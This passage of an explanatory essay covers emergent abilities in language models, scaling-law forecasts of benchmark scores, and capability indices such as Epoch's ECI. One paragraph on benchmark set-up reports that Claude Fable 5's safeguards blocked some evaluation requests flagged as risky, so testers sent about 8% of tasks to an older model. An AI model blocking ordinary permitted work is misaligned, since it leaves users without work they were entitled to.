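They did make forecasts on one question that resembles the argument about Go. Yudkowsky suspected that automatic theorem proving needed a key idea, as Go had needed the combination of neural networks and tree search. He gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be capable of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano agreed that people had invested little in the field and that easy gains were probably available, but he put the chance of gold at 4%, and later at about 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only modest evidence in his favour because he had given it about twice the probability that Christiano eventually did. We also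 can't tell from it whether a key idea or the enormous growth in investment was responsible.

Readers of the 2021 discussion soon had the same argument about GPT-3 that they'd had about AlphaGo. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, compared how well successive models predicted the next word in a standard collection of text. He found that GPT-3 had arrived only one or two years ahead of the trend, which he didn't think was very shocking. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody had learned from the trend in word prediction what GPT-3 would be able to do. He said nobody had used it to predict that a model of that size would pick up new tasks from a few examples.

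## Do language models acquire abilities suddenly as they grow?

Barnett measured GPT-3 by how well it predicted text, which improves very regularly as models grow. Branwen cared more about what a model can do, and researchers disagree about whether that improves regularly too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the claim that new abilities appear suddenly as contested.

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token. Its average prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%. As developers add training compute, *C*, the loss falls along a curve called a scaling law:

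$$\text{loss} = a\,C^{-b} + c$$

Researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to the results of training runs. The constant *c* is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Wei, Tay and colleagues point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that scaling curves for the loss span more than seven orders of magnitude.

A language model's loss is an average over an enormous variety of text, and any single task is a tiny part of it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a particular day. A model could abruptly get better at adding numbers without visibly changing its loss.

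### Three-digit addition and exam questions

Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example is arithmetic. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

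Their second example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Every version of DeepMind's model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The largest model is more than 45 times the size of any of those smaller ones, so this comparison alone can't show whether the improvement was sudden.

Wei and colleagues collected more than twenty such cases. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. One of their cases is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the problem.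 Google's PaLM then beat chance without the suggested change of design, using 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they helped only above a certain model size. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering beat asking for the answer directly only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. But Wei and colleagues didn't think these sizes were fixed, because better training data could make an ability appear in a smaller model.

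Ganguli and colleagues worried that a dangerous ability might, as with addition, be missing from every small model that a developer tests and then appear in the large one.

### How a smooth improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the models were improving smoothly and that the scoring made the improvement look abrupt.

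Suppose a correct answer is *L* tokens long, and the model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the scorer gives credit only when the whole answer is right, and mistakes are independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L \times \text{loss}}$$

because *p* equals *e* to the power of minus the loss on that token. Under the same assumptions, the average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). The table gives both for an answer of 20 tokens.

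| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Answers fully right | Average wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82% | 0.2 |

An increase from 0.50 to 0.80 removes six of the model's ten mistakes but barely changes the score. An increase from 0.90 to 0.99 removes fewer than two more, yet it raises the score by 70 percentage points. Anyone who saw only the third column would conclude that the model had learned almost nothing for a long time and then learned the task.

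Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes aren't independent. If a model's mistakes tend to cluster in the same answers, more of its answers will be fully right than the formula predicts, and the curve will be less steep.

The addition scores fit the formula well. The formula makes the loss on the answer proportional to −ln(accuracy), a quantity that is about 2.5 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.22 for the 175-billion-parameter model. So the loss on additions fell about elevenfold while the model grew a little more than thirteenfold. If the loss follows a power law in model size, extending it back to 6 billion parameters gives an accuracy of 0.6%, consistent with the figure of less than 1% that Ganguli and colleagues report. The scores are therefore compatible with steady improvement. But a model's overall loss falls far more slowly than this, and the formula doesn't explain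 why the loss on addition should fall so fast.

Multiple-choice questions distort measurements of progress differently, because the score depends on which option the model ranks first. A model that assigns a probability of 24% to the right answer and 26% to a wrong one scores zero on that question. If the two numbers swap, it gets full marks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a smoothly rising quantity crosses a threshold and the score goes from 0 to 1. In a test with many questions, the total jumps only if many of them cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

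### Rescored arithmetic, BIG-Bench and image models

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. First, they had the four publicly available GPT-3 models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. With all-or-nothing scoring, performance on the longer answers jumped. They then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved smoothly with size.

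"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also used more test questions. A model that is right 0.1% of the time will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so a small test can make a weak ability look absent. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under all-or-nothing scoring. This is good evidence that the small models had some ability to do arithmetic. The evidence that this ability improves smoothly with size is weaker, because there were only four models and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

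Second, they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the published cases of emergence. Researchers had used 39 main scoring rules for these tasks, but hand-labelled cases of emergence appeared under only four. More than 92% of the cases came from two rules, one that gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer and one that gives credit only for ranking the right option first. That figure would be weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway.

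Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct check on Google's LaMDA models, whose answers were public. They took the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also warned that a few jumps are likely to appear by chance, because BIG-Bench's roughly 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 families of models make about 88,000 combinations.

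Third, they deliberately produced "emergence" in image models, where nobody had reported it. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the reconstructions with an error below a cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger networks. Networks that classify handwritten characters behaved similarly when a group counted as correct only if every character in it was classified correctly.

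The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they don't show that scoring rules created the published jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say that earlier claims of emergent abilities may well be a mirage, but that language models could still have such abilities.

### Does partial credit answer the objection?

Jason Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that people often want exactly correct answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and wouldn't help the user.

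A language model can become useful suddenly even if the underlying change is gradual. Similarly, a Go program can go from losing matches to winning them while its rating climbs steadily. So whether arithmetic "emerged" in GPT-3 depends on whether one means the model's usefulness as a calculator or its chance of getting each digit right.

Wei's stronger point is that although edit distance makes GPT-3's progress look smooth after the fact, nobody had used it to predict how large a model must be to add correctly. A substitute measure that could make such predictions would be very valuable, but when Wei wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. His own group had found in 2022 that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance, but they couldn't tell from this when the scores would rise.

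He also argued that some jumps remain under a smoother measure. On a BIG-Bench task in which models convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, even the loss has a large kink. On other tasks, performance still rose sharply at the same model size when he used scores that give partial credit.

Some critics argued that the curves would look continuous if researchers trained models of more sizes. Wei accepts that this may be true in theory, but the scores would still be flat up to some size and then rise, and the flat part wouldn't help researchers predict the rise. He says some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. This unpredictability is the part of the original claim that matters most for safety, and a continuous curve doesn't refute it.

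### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds in the loss rather than model size. Size is a poor guide to what a model has learned. LLaMA-13B, for example, beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more text that was better filtered.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" (2024) compares more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 sets of questions, models with the same loss, or error in predicting text, had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the school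 mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese), every model scored at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Performance stays at chance until the loss falls below a threshold, then improves as the loss falls further. For models trained on a fixed amount of text, the loss depends on the number of parameters, so the threshold corresponds to a minimum model size. With more text, a smaller model can reach the same threshold.

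The threshold didn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. On the two exams, the probability that the models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues explain why a smooth improvement in this score needn't mean the models had learned anything. On questions with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, although neither model is more accurate than chance.

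Scores climb gradually past the threshold, however, so it marks a change of slope rather than a leap from nothing to mastery. The MMLU threshold may be partly due to models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions at all. That can't be the whole explanation, since GSM8K isn't multiple-choice and its threshold is about the same.

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to models trained on this text, divided into tokens this way. Outside such a controlled set, loss is a less reliable guide to task performance. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Du and colleagues don't claim that further thresholds exist at larger scales.

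### Luck in training

Most scaling curves are based on one model at each size. But training starts from random settings, so two runs with the same design and data can turn out differently. Suppose 10% of runs learn some skill at 1 billion parameters, 40% at 3 billion and 80% at 10 billion. If a developer trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures and then a success. The chance of learning the skill rises with each increase in size, but the developer's results make it look as if the skill appears suddenly at 10 billion parameters.

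In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times with different random starts. In one task, the models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from bad to good, while the average result and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

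There was still a real threshold in model size. No run succeeded below it, and a few did very well as soon as models passed it, but a typical run succeeded only at a much larger size. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the worst token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not explain the split.

Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took an existing model with half a billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last layers to random values and trained it again on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required form. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at 25% or above. With more than 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing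 or better. A model three times larger did so consistently with only 10%. These runs started with mostly the same parameter values, so they may understate or overstate how much complete training runs would differ. Many of the higher-scoring models had learned little more than how to give a valid answer.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, and examined ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model has to continue a sequence of numbers that has started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

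In the run that Baherwani and colleagues plotted, the probability of the right token stayed very low for a long time, then shot up between two saved copies of the model. Probability is a smooth measure, so the scoring can't have created the jump. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens the model uses. One part of this mechanism had learned to look at the previous token, and another had learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of 16 such parts into the copy saved just before the jump, that copy gained most of the ability.

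This is probably the best evidence that models can learn something suddenly, because it includes a mechanism and an experiment that tests it. But the models and tasks are very small. An exam like MMLU combines a huge number of skills, so the total score can rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly, at a different time.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports another kind of abrupt change. During training, models switched back and forth between ways of behaving on a specially built set of tests, even when the researchers measured probabilities, but were stable on ten common datasets. Whether researchers see sudden changes therefore depends a good deal on what they test, as well as how they score it.

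### Can small models predict a large model's scores?

Whether abilities appear suddenly would matter much less if developers could forecast scores reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt. A scaling law fitted to models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute accurately predicted its final loss. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It recorded these forecasts before training finished.

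For the programming problems, OpenAI used the average of −ln(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem. It assumed that this number falls as a power of compute:

$$-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\,C^{-k}$$

Schaeffer and colleagues' formula implies this relationship when the loss on the answer follows a power law. OpenAI also partly answered Wei's challenge by using a smooth measure to forecast exact success. Low pass rates are measurable if a model makes enough attempts, so a small model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries still provides useful data.

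But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method requires the small models' pass rates to be above zero. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The method therefore worked for problems that small models could already solve occasionally, but the most worrying kind of emergence involves abilities that small models apparently lack entirely.

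OpenAI also gives an example of a result that a trend line would have predicted wrongly. A task called Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model can judge if a bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Wei considers this one of the clearest cases of emergence.

Later work suggests that a thousandfold extrapolation is ambitious. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested a similar law on mathematics problems, using Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the largest model's results from those of smaller models. For up to 100 attempts per problem, the forecasts were reliable only when the smaller models included one with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute.

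### Why some tasks have no usable trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, were too noisy to use or showed no trend. A task counted as predictable only if its scores closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so some of the other tasks may follow another regular curve.

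Small changes to an experiment also mattered. Scores on one test of common sense rose and fell with scale in one research group's models but improved steadily in another's, although the groups had trained on some of the same text. In another comparison, the text used to measure the loss determined which training data seemed better. These reversals are more worrying than the 39%, because they mean a good fit in one laboratory may not carry over to another.

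Multiple-choice scoring makes a model's performance harder to predict from compute, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They started with the log of the probability that a model gives to the right answer among all possible continuations. On a set of school science questions, this was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they considered only the listed options and rescaled those probabilities to add up to 100%, and it fell further when they scored the answers as right or wrong.

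Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. If a larger model raises the right answer's probability from 2% to 6%, but raises a tempting wrong answer's from 1% to 7%, it now gets the question wrong even though it has improved at predicting the right answer. Using the Brier score removed the jumps in the 2023 work on LaMDA, but it didn't solve this problem, because a curve without jumps can still be hard to predict.

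Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, they trained models in 130 experiments and found that −ln(accuracy) followed a simple power law in compute on 12 popular benchmarks. They used the same form as OpenAI, but adjusted it for guessing on multiple-choice tests. Their predictions for larger models were off by two percentage points on average, and by almost six on GSM8K.

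The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the whole training recipe, extrapolated to at most 6.7 times the compute in their fit, and excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance. Lourie and colleagues examined other people's models and didn't select tasks where performance was likely to be predictable. Forecasts seem to work for a developer's next, somewhat larger model on tests where its current models already score above chance.

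Researchers can also train a neural network to learn the typical shape of scaling curves, instead of choosing a formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains one on the scores and token-by-token losses of openly available models. The network's predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for logistic curves. It also worked on model families and tasks that weren't in its training data.

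### Giving small models part of the answer

Scores of zero remain the main obstacle, because many different curves fit a row of zeros. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues proposed making the test easier until small models could score above zero. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token.

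They found that accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger, and that a stronger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. Leaving out a floor and a ceiling that the full version includes, their formula is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where *C* is now the logarithm of compute or model size and *H* is the strength of the hint. This is the logistic curve from educational testing again, with the hint making up for missing ability. The researchers fit it to small models at every hint level, then set *H* to zero and *C* to the size of the large model.

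Van Adrichem and colleagues ran their most detailed test on Delphi, a series of models built for studying scaling, using the mathematics problems of GSM8K. Without hints, the models scored near zero up to about 10<sup>22</sup> operations of training compute. With half the words of the solution visible, models with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. Using only models with up to 10<sup>20</sup> operations and the third kind of hint, the researchers predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute, 25.9%, to within three points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to a tenth of the target's compute barely improved it.

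Across several families of models and three tests, including the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, hints reduced the typical prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. This is a large improvement in the kind of case Wei had called unpredictable. It also makes it hard to argue that a small model that scores zero has learned nothing relevant to the task.

However, van Adrichem and colleagues made their forecasts when the large models already existed, and chose the shape of their formula after seeing how models of all sizes responded to hints. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 was a stricter test in this respect, because OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended.

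The method also needs a test with worked solutions, and a scaling law can't forecast the score on a test that nobody has written. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that developers may not know about a whole area of ability until someone happens to give the model the right input.

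## How are many language-model tests combined into one measure of progress?

Even a good test can be used to compare new language models for only a few years. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and some recent ones have done so within months. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026. By June, on a revised version, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% and Claude Fable 5 scored 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* then reported 98% for the company's next flagship model, which leaves almost no room to show that a later model is better.

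Harder tests, by contrast, can't distinguish between weaker models. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although the second was much more capable. So no single test can measure progress from 2023 to late 2026, and a chart that switched tests would drop towards zero at each switch.

### Linking tests through shared models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the short records from many benchmarks into one long record. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assigns each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The logistic curve used in educational testing converts these three numbers into the model's expected score on the whole benchmark.

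The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can probably answer most of the others, so scores rise steeply once models reach that level.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles). A model's index score has to rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but by only 13 points for the same improvement on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, but it saturates sooner.

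The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. For example, Meta's Llama 2-70B, from 2023, has a score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while GPT-5, from 2025, has a score on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice paper for a much harder school contest. GPT-4o mini took both tests, so its scores connect the two models.

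| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 | – | 87% | 6.80 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and set GSM8K's difficulty at zero. A model's distance above or below a test's difficulty is then the natural logarithm of its odds of success.

1. Llama 2-70B's odds on GSM8K are 70 to 30, which gives it an ability of 0.85.
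2. GPT-4o mini's odds on the same test are 91 to 9, so its ability is 2.31.
3. GPT-4o mini's 7% on OTIS Mock AIME puts it 2.59 below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 4.90.
4. GPT-5's 87% puts it 1.90 above that difficulty, at 6.80.

GPT-5 comes out 5.95 units above Llama 2-70B. Based on the same numbers, Llama 2-70B's predicted score on OTIS Mock AIME is a little under 2%.

This answer depends heavily on which model links the two tests. GPT-4 also took both, scoring 92% and 1%, and using it as the link gives a gap of 8.1 units, more than a third larger. The two linking models differ by only six percentage points on the contest paper, but near the bottom of the curve that is a large difference in odds.

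Ho and colleagues therefore estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, adjusting them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and left out models with results on three or fewer. The estimated abilities rise in a fairly straight line over time. The method doesn't assume this trend, because the fit uses no release dates or figures for training compute.

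### The zero and the unit

The unit of the scale is as arbitrary as its zero, since doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope would leave all the predictions unchanged. In the paper, Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale once used the freezing and boiling points of water. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models, which were released about 14 months apart.

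The scores of the two anchor models have no uncertainty, by definition. Every other score is measured relative to them and tends to be less certain the further it is from them. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1 scores 149.6, with a 90% interval just over two points wide. The weakest model on the list, a small one from 2023, scores 54, with an interval 39 points wide.

In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis compares this to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Still, some evidence suggests that the spacing is useful. Ho and colleagues found that their ability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the length of task that models can finish, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks.

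### The record scores of 2026

The table lists models that set records on the index in 2026. The intervals come from the September data, so the last two models have none.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
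| GPT-6 Astra | September | 166, later 169 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | – |

Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, and the uncertainty interval for each score is about six points wide, so GPT-5.5 Pro may well have been the more capable model. Fable 5.2's five-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is harder to explain by noise. Record scores also tend to be slightly too high, because a model is more likely to set a record when its score is an overestimate.

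Epoch AI has published two scores for GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166, while the 11 November 2026 issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gives 169 as the record that Fable 5.2 had broken. Neither is necessarily a mistake, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if its own results don't. If several new models do worse than expected on a benchmark, refitting raises that benchmark's estimated difficulty, and an older model that did well on it gains points. GPT-5.6 Sol's score was also different in two places, at 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's comparison.

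Epoch has also changed its method. It calculated the September intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data, but it now uses a Bayesian fit, which directly produces a range of plausible values for each score. An earlier change affected the scores themselves. The index used to rate each setting of a model separately, which gave GPT-5 150.0 at medium reasoning effort and 149.6 at high effort. It now uses a model's best result across all settings, as Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method* describes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score was 142.5 in an early edition and 146.9 by September 2026.

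Scores from different editions therefore shouldn't be compared directly. Comparing Fable 5.2's 174 with GPT-6 Astra's original 166 would make Fable 5.2's record margin eight points instead of five.

The index will also need a steady supply of harder tests. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, so it couldn't rate a model that scored 95% on everything. But Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them. A reader of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the launch post, thought Epoch should have used older, saturated benchmarks to extend the index back before 2023. That would have tested whether the links between tests still hold when one generation of tests replaces another.

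### Better at mathematics, worse at software

GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall when Lee compared them, but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Its mathematics score of 170 was a record. Epoch puts these subject scores on the same scale as the general score, so a mathematics score of 170 means that a model did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170.

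Which model leads overall therefore depends on the mix of tests. With more software benchmarks and fewer mathematical ones, Fable 5.1 could have come first. Epoch tries to choose benchmarks that are varied, widely used and economically valuable, but Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The grouping of questions also matters, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any questions.

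One number still predicts most results fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Ho and colleagues cite a separate analysis by Greg Burnham, which found that two numbers explain most of the variation. The first is roughly general ability, and the second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", is good coding combined with poor vision and mathematics.

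A benchmark that counts only right answers can also miss most of a model's improvement. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra a test of factual knowledge. The model answered only modestly more questions correctly than its predecessor. But when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know, compared with 92% for its predecessor.

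### The set-up behind a score

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model on the same set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it carry forward notes it selected. It scored 99.9%, and cost less to run, with software that preserved its reasoning between steps and compressed long conversations. Expressed as odds, the scores are less than 2 to 1 and 999 to 1. Comparing the second score with an older model's result on the standard software would overstate how much the model itself had improved.

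Safety measures also complicate scoring. Claude Fable 5's safeguards blocked some requests they flagged as risky, and testers had to decide whether to count these as failures or pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the older model took over on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. Counting those tasks as failures shows more accurately what a customer would get, but less accurately what the model can do.

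Developers can also train a model on material that resembles the tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. If so, the index makes those models look closer to the frontier than they are. Developers may publish only their best results, though Epoch limits the effect of this by running many tests itself and using independent leaderboards.

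An index that combines forty benchmarks is harder to train for than any single test. But combining the tests doesn't help if most developers train for the same kinds of question, because all their scores will rise together. In November 2026, Hong found that even the index's top two models didn't meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Ratings from votes

Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, tests models on visitors' requests instead of fixed questions. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site rates the models with the chess rating formula, treating each vote as a game.

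These ratings have no maximum, and visitors keep sending new requests, so developers can't memorise the questions. But the ratings measure only how often people prefer one answer to another. If most visitors ask for things that every leading model does well, a model that is far better at research mathematics will win few extra votes.

People may also prefer an answer for its style. In its own test of office work, Artificial Analysis rates the quality of the analysis separately from the presentation. GPT-6 Astra rated higher than its predecessor on analysis and lower on presentation. A single vote would combine the two, and how much each counted would depend on the voter.

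In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Chatbot Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Some developers could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. The researchers counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of 27 results inflates a rating even when the versions are equally good. If chance gives each measured rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating among 27 equally good versions will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ, so some of the gain from choosing the best is real, but the published rating doesn't show how much.

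Large companies also received far more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI got 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. To test whether having this data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% with no data from the site to 49.9% when that data made up 70% of the mixture.

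The site's operators disputed some of the findings and defended testing before release. Training on the requests that people actually send may make a chatbot more useful to those people, so it isn't necessarily cheating. But it makes the rating a worse guide to how the chatbot will do on other kinds of work. The Epoch index leaves out ratings of this type because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

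### The price of a fixed score

Researchers can also measure progress by choosing a score and tracking how much it costs to reach. This avoids the problem of units, since a dollar is the same size at every level of ability. It also captures progress that a ranking by score misses. In one of Artificial Analysis's comparisons, GPT-6 Astra got the same score as Claude Fable 5.1 for about 40% less per task.

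In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, or halving roughly every three months. In one example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the overall estimate.

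Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. In another study, the expected cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

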